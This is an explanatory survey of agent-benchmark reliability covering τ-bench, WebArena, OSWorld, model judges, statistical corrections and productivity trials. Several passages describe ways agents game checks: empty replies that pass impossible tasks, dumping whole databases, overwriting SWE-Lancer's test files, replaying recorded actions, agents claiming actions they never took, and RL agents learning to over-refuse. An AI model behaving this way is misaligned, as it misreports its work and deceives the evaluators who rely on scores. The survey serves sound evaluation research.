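In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the goal state is the same as the starting state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

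The check correctly requires the database to stay unchanged, but it passes an agent that says nothing as well as one that correctly refuses. This makes ordinary scores hard to interpret. Princeton University's leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* lists a success rate of 56% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which is 28 of the 50 tasks. An agent that does nothing passes 19 tasks, so a score of 56% guarantees success on only 9 of the other 31.

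WebArena also has impossible tasks, for which the expected answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model that compares answers accepted an empty reply as correct. Even without this fault, a tendency to give up can raise a score. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, telling GPT-3.5 to stop when a task seemed impossible raised its overall success rate from 6.2% to 8.8%, but its success rate on the possible tasks rose only from 6.1% to 6.4%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4's overall score from 14.4% to 11.7%, because GPT-4 gave up on more than half of the possible tasks.

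Loose string matching also lets agents pass without doing the task. In one WebArena task, the agent has to give the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. The program only checks that both appear in the answer, so an agent that listed every customer would pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that loose matching and the accepted empty replies overstate agents' performance on WebArena by 1.4–5.2%. In τ-bench, an agent that copies out the whole database passes a further 2% of the airline tasks.

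The researchers turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three rules for end-state checks:

- The goal should include every state that a successful agent could reach.
- The check should cover records that ought to stay the same as well as those that ought to change.
- The required change should be complex enough that a trivial or random action is unlikely to produce it.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend providing a program that solves every task, to prove that each one is possible, and reporting results for a trivial agent. They also advise keeping the answers and tests where the agent cannot access them. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, let agents overwrite its test files, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had faults in how they judged results and seven had faults in their tasks.

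### Correct results that the checks rejected

Two audits from 2026 looked for the opposite error. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models read every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on. The team concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because the agent had done the task in 10.7% of the runs and the task was broken in 4.7%.

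| Benchmark | What the check inspects | Failures reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| OSWorld | Final state of a desktop computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

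WebArena, for example, failed an agent that had correctly listed which five of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The WorkArena result suggests that checking specific database fields is more reliable than matching free text, but it covers only 24 runs, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Checking a computer's state does not by itself prevent errors, since OSWorld's checks rejected valid solutions that their designers had not foreseen.

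*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every failure of GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. It tested four set-ups, which differed in how many steps the agent could take and whether it received written guidance on how to do similar tasks.

| Set-up | Success according to the program | Success after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guidance | 29.7% | 35.2% |
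| 15 steps, with guidance | 29.7% | 37.0% |
| 25 steps, no guidance | 26.1% | 34.5% |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 30.9% | 38.2% |

The review raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, often because the check had rejected correct answers in the wrong format or missed successful changes. The order of the four set-ups stayed the same, except that the review broke a tie, but some differences between them shrank. Without guidance, the agent had seemed to complete six fewer tasks when allowed more steps. After the review, the difference was only one task.

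These audits don't contradict the finding that WebArena overstates performance, because a benchmark can accept some bad answers and also reject some good ones. The errors may partly cancel out. Both 2026 audits examined only failures, so they could only raise scores, and the corrected figures may still include undeserved passes.

### Corrected benchmarks and their effect on rankings

Princeton's cleaned version of τ-bench, described in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The other 24 had faults such as wrong goal states, ambiguous instructions, or answers that broke the airline's rules, such as cancelling a flight that the rules said not to cancel. *SABER* (2025) re-audited the retail tasks as well. Some told the agent to "pay with the credit card" when the customer had several cards on file. *SABER* corrected the tasks instead of dropping them and released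 the result as τ-Bench Verified. The maintainers of τ-bench now mark the original as outdated, and in March 2026 they released their own corrected tasks.

According to SABER, the faults capped scores and blurred the differences between models. In an invented example, 20% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and 10% pass whatever the agent does. Two agents that complete 50% and 70% of the remaining tasks would score 45% and 59%. The better agent still comes first, but its lead falls from 20 points to 14, so chance could more easily reverse the order.

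Faults can also change a ranking directly if they favour one agent's habits, such as refusing often or writing answers in the expected format. The clearest case is the do-nothing agent that beat GPT-4o. There is less evidence on how often this happens between serious agents, and all four set-ups in the WebArena audit used the same model.

*WebArena Verified* corrects the checks in the older WebArena benchmark. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced word matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a date or a number. Agents must also report their results in a fixed format with an explicit status, which distinguishes an empty reply from a deliberate "N/A". The checks use the agent's answer and a record of the browser's network traffic. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* guide, developers can therefore re-score old runs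 without restarting the websites, for example after correcting a check.

### Passing by replaying a recording

An end-state check accepts any route, including one the agent did not find by itself. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded successful runs by a leading model and wrote a small script that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. The table compares the script with the model on OSWorld and on two phone benchmarks, MobileWorld and the researchers' own DigiWorld.

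| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Replay script | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The script works on the first two because each task always starts from the same state. It can succeed more often than the model because it needs only one success to copy. Its expected success rate is the model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k recorded attempts succeeds. If the model completes a task 40% of the time and k is 3, the script succeeds 78% of the time. D'Oro and colleagues argue that pass@k is a poor measure for agents that change things. A programmer can throw away failed code, but a failed payment attempt may already have sent money to the wrong person.

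The experiment shows that OSWorld could not distinguish a memorized solution from a skilled one, though not that any model had memorized the benchmark. This matters because developers may train models on recordings of the same tasks. DigiWorld prevents replay by varying the data, the appearance of the apps and the starting screen.

AndroidWorld varies its tasks too, drawing names, dates and other details at random. One agent's success rate was 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% in three runs with different details. A difference of a few points between two agents may therefore arise because one got easier versions of the tasks. A fair comparison requires running each agent several times or giving both the same details.

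### Writing and generating checks

A good check takes a lot of work to write. Three authors wrote WebArena's programs for tasks that involve navigating or changing a website, and whoever wrote a check had to carry out the whole task and examine the states along the way. To spread this effort over more tasks, WebArena uses 241 templates with replaceable details, which gave about three tasks each. AndroidWorld's templates produce millions of variations, but each check must work for every possible name, date and file.

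Recent suites written or reviewed by hand are still fairly small. *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 web applications. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) has 480 tasks, each reviewed by hand, and uses the same kinds of check as WebArena.

Language models can do part of this work. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of harmful requests to web agents, used GPT-4o mini to draft 200 of its 500 tasks, including the expected results. People still had to review every draft, correct the expected results, and add whatever the task needed to the websites, such as a product in the shop.

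In VeriEnv (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), coding agents build working copies of real websites, and language models generate tasks for them. Agents can train safely on these copies, while programs check the results in each copy's database. The value of this approach depends on what share of the generated tasks have a correct check, and published figures for that share are hard to find. It is unlikely to be close to 100% without careful filtering, since nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks had faults even though people wrote them.

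Developers can automatically filter out some faulty tasks by confirming that a known solution passes the check and that doing nothing fails it, unless refusal is the right response. This removes impossible and trivial tasks, but it does not detect a goal state that leaves out a valid alternative. It also misses errors that occur when the same model writes the instruction and the check and makes the same mistake in both.

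DigiWorld combined 15 apps and 387 scenarios with different data, designs and starting screens, then used a program to keep only the combinations that were possible, consistent and not already completed at the start. This left more than 3.2 million configurations. Because they are variations on 387 scenarios, they are a better test of how reliably an agent does those tasks than of how many kinds of task it can do.

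### Running costs and upkeep

A checking program costs almost nothing to run once somebody has written it, and most of the expense comes from the agent. On Princeton's leaderboard, running o4-mini on all 50 airline tasks cost $11.36, or about 23 cents each. AndroidWorld needs 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space, and can run on a laptop. Its best-known early agent averaged 3.9 minutes per task when it used screenshots, so one pass through the 116 tasks would take about seven and a half hours on a single simulated phone.

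*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, recommends using programs that check results as the reward for reinforcement learning, because they are fast and always give the same verdict on the same result. But an agent trained this way can learn to exploit any fault in the checks, as it can with similarity scores. For example, an agent trained on τ-bench's original airline tasks could raise its reward by refusing more requests.

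Checks can also stop working over time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because their checks relied on details of public websites that had since changed. This lowered the score of the agent UI-TARS on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Hosting the websites oneself avoids most of these failures, but not all. *Web$hell* (2026) used WebArena Verified but had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they need could not be downloaded. AndroidWorld reduces the problem by fixing the version of every app and setting the phone's clock to the same minute in October 2023 before each task.

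### Tasks that a program cannot easily check

Programs are poor at judging open-ended writing. WebArena's check for the question about New York would also accept the post "Nobody should bring a car in NYC", which is not a question. But requiring exact wording would reject good posts. A program can confirm that an agent sent an email to the right person with the right attachment, but not that the email is tactful or explains the problem well.

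Benchmark builders therefore tend to choose tasks with a definite answer. In TimeWarp, programs can check 229 of the 231 goals, and a language model judges the other two. AdaptArena tests whether agents can infer a user's preferences, but each task has a single correct result once the agent knows the relevant preference. People often make requests that several results would satisfy, such as "find me a nice hotel near the conference". A success rate on tasks with one right answer may not carry over to such requests.

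On a live website, an outside evaluator cannot reset the company's database or read it to see whether a booking exists, and a test purchase costs real money. The site may also block the agent. In the AssistantBench runs that Dong and colleagues reviewed, broken search engines and tests meant to keep out bots were among the causes of failure. A working copy of the site solves these problems, but it goes out of date when the company changes the original.

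## Model judges and small samples of real outcomes

When no program can check the result and there are too many runs for people to review, many researchers use a model judge, a language model that reads a record of the run and decides whether the agent succeeded. A judge can accept a correct result that nobody anticipated, but it makes mistakes. Researchers can use a few human labels to measure those mistakes and partly correct for them.

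### How WebJudge grades a run

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, together with a judge called WebJudge. A long run can produce more than 100 screenshots. Some earlier judges saw only the last one and missed what happened before it, while others received all of them, which could be more than the model could handle. WebJudge selects screenshots in three steps:

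1. A language model reads the task and lists its key points, which are the requirements it states. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and a minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores it from 1 to 5 for how much it shows of the steps or evidence the task needs. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and a list of the agent's actions. It writes out its reasoning and answers "success" or "failure".

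WebJudge ignores the agent's final message, because agents sometimes describe things there that never happened. Its instructions for the last step are strict. If the task asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the run fails. If the task asks for the cheapest item, the agent has to use the site's sorting function, unless the page already shows every item. These rules partly grade the agent's method instead of the result, so an agent that found the cheapest item by reading several pages of listings could fail.

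Xue and colleagues ran six agents on the 300 tasks. At least two people labelled every run, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares these labels with WebJudge's verdicts using OpenAI's o4-mini model.

| Agent | Success, according to people | Success, according to WebJudge | Runs with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
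| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs on average. A judge that used the same model but saw only the last screenshot agreed on 79.5%. These figures are less impressive for the weaker agents, since a judge that marked every Agent-E run as a failure would agree with people 72% of the time.

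The judge estimated SeeAct's success rate almost exactly, even though it misjudged 14.7% of runs. The figures imply that it wrongly passed about 7% of all runs and wrongly failed about 8%, so the errors nearly cancelled out. But nearly a quarter of the runs it passed were failures, which matters to a developer who wants to train on successful runs. The judge put Operator ahead of Claude Computer Use 3.7, as people did, but by 11 points rather than the 5 that people found.

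### What happened to earlier claims of success

Before this study, developers had reported success rates of 87% for OpenAI's Operator and 89% for Browser Use on WebVoyager, an older benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 websites. On Online-Mind2Web, human graders passed 61% of Operator's runs and 30% of Browser Use's.

Human grading accounts for only part of the drop, because the new tasks were also harder. A simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues also told the six agents not to use Google, and stopped Browser Use after 25 steps.

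*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham et al., 2026) stayed closer to the original benchmark. The team revised it into 535 tasks that name the website to use, have updated dates and come with written success criteria. Two researchers reviewed each run and agreed 95.9% of the time. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks, ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. Here too, the tasks had changed, since the team replaced some of the easiest ones. Several team members work for Emergence AI, which develops Agent-E, a competitor of Operator.

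Their audit of earlier evaluations is more informative than the new score. Published WebVoyager results came from different versions of the test. Some developers counted a run as a failure if a site's bot check blocked the agent, and others did not report how they counted these runs. Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another company changed a task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars.

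Browser Use's developers also had people recheck only the runs that an automatic judge had marked as failed or unclear. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 20% of successes and 20% of failures. The judge passes 48 successes and 8 failures, so the reported success rate is 56%. If people then review only the 44 runs the judge marked as failed, they find 12 more successes, and the reported rate rises to 68%. The review corrects 12 verdicts but moves the rate further from the true 60%, because nobody rechecks the 8 failures that the judge passed.

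### Judges and checking programs against experts

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. They then tested 12 judges on precision (the share of runs a judge passed that had succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs it passed). No judge reached 70% precision. The benchmarks' own checking programs had 83.8% precision but 55.9% recall. One program required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the park's name.

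The table shows success rates on WebArena.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated the agents' success by 5 to 19 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error. The programs understated success, but they and the judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher.

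The judge often made mistakes by accepting the agent's claims. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

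Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on the same collection. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, close to that of the programs. But it rejected so many successful runs that its estimates of agents' success rates were off by 10.5 points on average, slightly more than the programs' 9.8. With GPT-4o, its precision was lower, at 73.7%, which makes it a worse judge for selecting training examples, but its estimates of success rates were off by only 5.9 points.

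### A different lead from the same runs

The judges in both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But a judge's verdict also depends on the question it is asked. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked newer judges two questions about the same runs, using the same records each time. The runs were by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL on 300 tasks from AgentRewardBench. One question was whether the agent had probably succeeded, and the other was whether the record supported the claim that it had.

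With a judge called Astra, which saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the final screenshot, changing the question lowered Claude's success rate from 26.7% to 14.5% and Qwen's from 18.3% to 13.2%. Claude's lead fell from 8.3 points to 1.3, and the 95% interval for this reduction is 3.7 to 10.5 points. Claude's lead also shrank with the other two judges, from 6.0 to 4.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 9.5 to 7.5 with Kimi K2.5, but chance could explain those changes.

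The stricter question lowered Claude's score more than Qwen's because more of Claude's runs left the result uncertain. When Astra could also answer "unresolved", it gave that verdict on 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's. It found clear evidence of failure in 62.5% of Claude's runs and 74.3% of Qwen's. The smaller lead therefore does not show that Claude's advantage was an illusion. Claude led by 10.7 points according to the experts' labels, which is closer to the result from the more lenient question, and by 0.7 points according to the benchmarks' own programs.

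Better records can settle some uncertain cases. In one task, the agents had to order a "Development Laptop (PC)", but the confirmation page named a Dell XPS 13. Astra judged that Qwen had bought the wrong product until the researchers added the product page, which showed that both names referred to the same laptop. Another task asked for the product in the second row and second column. The earlier screenshots alone did not make clear whether the agents had clicked the right one. After the researchers added each product's position on the page, Astra correctly judged that Claude had and Qwen had not.

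### Correcting a judge with a few trusted labels

An evaluator who can afford a hundred human labels can use them to correct a judge's verdicts on a much larger number of runs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For a success rate, it takes this form:

Corrected rate = judge's pass rate on all runs + (people's pass rate on the sample − judge's pass rate on the sample)

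Suppose a model judge passes 70% of 1,000 runs. People label a random sample of 100 of these runs and pass 55%, while the judge passes 68% of the same sample. The judge's pass rate is 13 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 runs is 70 − 13 = 57%.

The method needs no assumption about how the judge reaches its verdicts, but a more accurate judge gives a more precise estimate. To calculate the uncertainty, score each sampled run 1 if only the people passed it, −1 if only the judge did, and 0 if they agreed. The variance of these scores is s². For n labelled runs out of N:

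Standard error = √((1 − n/N) × s² ÷ n)

If the judge passed 15 of the sampled runs that people failed, and failed 2 that people passed, s² is about 0.155 and the standard error is 3.7 points. The corrected 95% interval for the success rate on the 1,000 runs is about 50% to 64%. The 100 human labels alone would give an estimate of 55%, with an interval from 46% to 64%. Without a judge, an evaluator would need about 150 labels to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one, so the judge saves about 50 labels here but does not replace human review.

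A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If it wrongly passed 27 of the sampled runs and wrongly failed 14, the pass rates and the corrected estimate would be the same as before. But the margin of error would be about 12 points either way, compared with 9 for the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the predictions are:

Weighted estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all runs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

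Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. In the example, the best λ is about 0.72 for the better judge, which gives 56.4%, and about 0.17 for the poor one, which gives 55.3%.

### When the correction fails

The labelled runs have to be a random sample of the runs the estimate is about. If people label only the runs the judge failed, the correction can never lower the estimate. In the earlier example of an agent that succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, people would pass 12 of the 44 runs the judge had failed, or 27%, so the formula would give 56% + 27% = 83%.

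A correction for one agent may also be wrong for another. On WebArena, GPT-4o overstated Claude's success rate by 9.0 points when used as a judge. Subtracting 9.0 points from GPT-4o's figure for Qwen2.5-VL would give 43.6%, still about 10 points above the experts' 33.3%. Evaluators therefore need new labels when they change the agent, the tasks or the judge, and after they train an agent to satisfy the judge.

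Using the same labels to improve the judge and to correct it makes the judge look more accurate than it is. To reuse scarce labels, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide them into groups, train a predictor on all but one group, measure its errors on the group left out, and repeat this for each group.

The intervals are approximations that work best with many labels and a fair number of disagreements. If people and the judge agree on all 100 sampled runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3%. The method also treats the human labels as correct. When a second expert relabelled some of the runs in AgentRewardBench, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time on whether a run had succeeded.

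### Estimating the difference between two agents

Correcting two agents' scores separately can make the comparison between them worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the judge's estimate of the success rate was 6.5 points too low for Qwen and 5.8 too low for Claude, so its estimate of Claude's lead was off by only 0.7 points. They then adjusted each agent's score using the judge's error rates on separate labelled runs. Both scores became more accurate, but one was now 1.5 points too low and the other 5.4 too high, so the error in the lead grew to 6.9 points.

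They recommend estimating the lead directly. People label both agents' runs on a random sample of tasks, and the evaluator applies the weighted formula to the differences between the agents instead of to their pass rates. With 50 tasks (100 labelled runs), this lowered the mean squared error by 17% to 37% compared with using the labels alone. By the usual formula for sampling from 300 tasks, labelling 8 to 22 more tasks would give about the same improvement.

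With only 50 tasks, the method identified the agent that experts preferred in 48% to 62% of repeated samples, compared with 41% for the labels alone. In most of the other samples, the interval was too wide to determine a winner, even though Claude led by 10.7 points in the experts' labels.

### Two trials of programming with AI

All these methods estimate whether an agent completed a task, but not whether using it helped anyone get more work done. A randomized trial can measure this by randomly choosing who uses the AI or which tasks they use it for, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

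METR, which also ran the study of maintainers' reviews of AI patches discussed earlier, ran such a trial in the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly decided, with even odds, whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

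Change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers reported their own working times, but they did so task by task and usually recorded their screens, and the researchers reviewed recordings of 29% of the hours in detail. The gap between belief and measurement is a strong reason not to rely on users' impressions of how much time a tool saves.

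The result applies to experienced people working on large projects they knew well, and only to the tasks they chose to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more.

This problem became much worse in the follow-up. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld tasks they did not want to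 do without AI, and some people refused to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

A trial like this becomes harder to run as the tool becomes more useful, because people are less willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and data on ordinary use. Usage data cover many more people and tasks at little cost, but people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. METR (2026) also considers surveys a cheap but flawed complement, because respondents struggle with complex questions about quantities.

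### Benchmark gains and time saved

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmark results with how much the models helped programmers. In the study, 243 people, most of them students, had 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks. Some worked without AI, while others used one of seven models, either as a chat assistant or as a tool that suggested the next lines of code.

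People generally worked faster with models that scored higher on the benchmark, but the gains were not proportional. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b's, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster (−11.2% to 24.6%). GPT-4o brought no significant further improvement. With about 30 people per group, the intervals overlap too much to show where the benefits level off. The study is better evidence that a large benchmark gain doesn't guarantee a similar gain for users.

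How often people accepted a model's code suggestions was a poor guide to how much time it saved them. They accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's suggestions and only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's, but GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds per task and CodeLlama-34b saved a similar 64. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a larger trial, which randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with none. The productivity gains varied considerably by type of task.

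### Offline scores and A/B tests

Companies with many users can run A/B tests, randomized trials that give different users different versions of a product. Each test needs users and time, so developers want an offline score that predicts the result. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tested one such score at Meta. A model read an assistant's replies to a fixed set of conversations and estimated whether the user would come back within six hours. The researchers compared its scores with the results of 113 later A/B comparisons, which measured user engagement over seven days.

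The score alone predicted a clear rise or fall in 72 comparisons. It was right in 24, and in 31 the A/B test showed a significant change in the opposite direction. A formula that combined the score with three other facts known before the test was right in 58 of 75 predictions and never got the direction wrong. Most of this improvement came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers, where one of the added facts was which model belonged to the higher tier. Among models in the same tier, the formula was only slightly better than the score alone, and chance could explain the difference.

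Engagement is also a weak measure of benefit. A user may come back because the assistant was helpful, or because it failed and the problem remains.

An A/B test can even favour the worse model, because users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two writing assistants. Both give usable replies to 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. The new model's first replies are often excellent, so most of its users try something difficult next, while most of the old model's users make another routine request.

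| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Second requests, routine and difficult | 80 and 10 | 10 and 80 |
| Usable replies to its own users' second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Usable replies to the old model's mix of second requests | 83.3% | 87.8% |

The A/B test counts the second row and favours the old model, although the new one is at least as good on both kinds of request. The new model gains 4.4 points on the same mix of requests but loses 15.6 points because its users make harder requests. Li proves that the two methods must rank the models the same way if the difference between the models on the same requests is large enough compared with the effect of this shift. Reporting results separately for routine and difficult requests would reveal the problem in the example.

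### Cost, speed and typical errors

METR's first trial cost roughly $74,000 in programmers' pay alone, based on about 490 hours at $150 an hour. The table compares such trials with the cheaper methods.

| Method | Cost | Speed | What it can cover | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of code | Work to write them, very little to run them | Usually seconds to minutes | Code that can run in a test environment | Rejecting good code that differs from one solution, or missing faults that no test looks for |
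| End-state checks | Work to build the environment and write a check for each task, very little to run it | Usually seconds after the agent stops | Tasks with a definite result that a program can inspect | Rejecting a correct result nobody anticipated, or missing harm outside the records it inspects |
| Model judges | From a few model calls per run to one or more per screenshot | Usually minutes | Most tasks that leave a readable record, including those on live websites | Believing an agent's false account, by amounts that differ between agents |
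| Corrected judges | The judge's cost plus perhaps 100 human labels for each agent | Hours or days, depending on the labelling | The same tasks as judges, but only for the agents and kinds of run in the sample | Wide intervals, and bias if the sample is not random |
| Expert review | Skilled work on every output | Days or weeks | Qualities that programs miss, such as whether code will be easy to maintain | Disagreement between experts, and approval of work that later fails in use |
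| Randomized trials and A/B tests | Participants' pay, or a product with many users | About a week for an A/B test, often months for a trial | Effects on the people and tasks that take part | Missing the people and tasks that depend most on AI, or measuring engagement instead of benefit |
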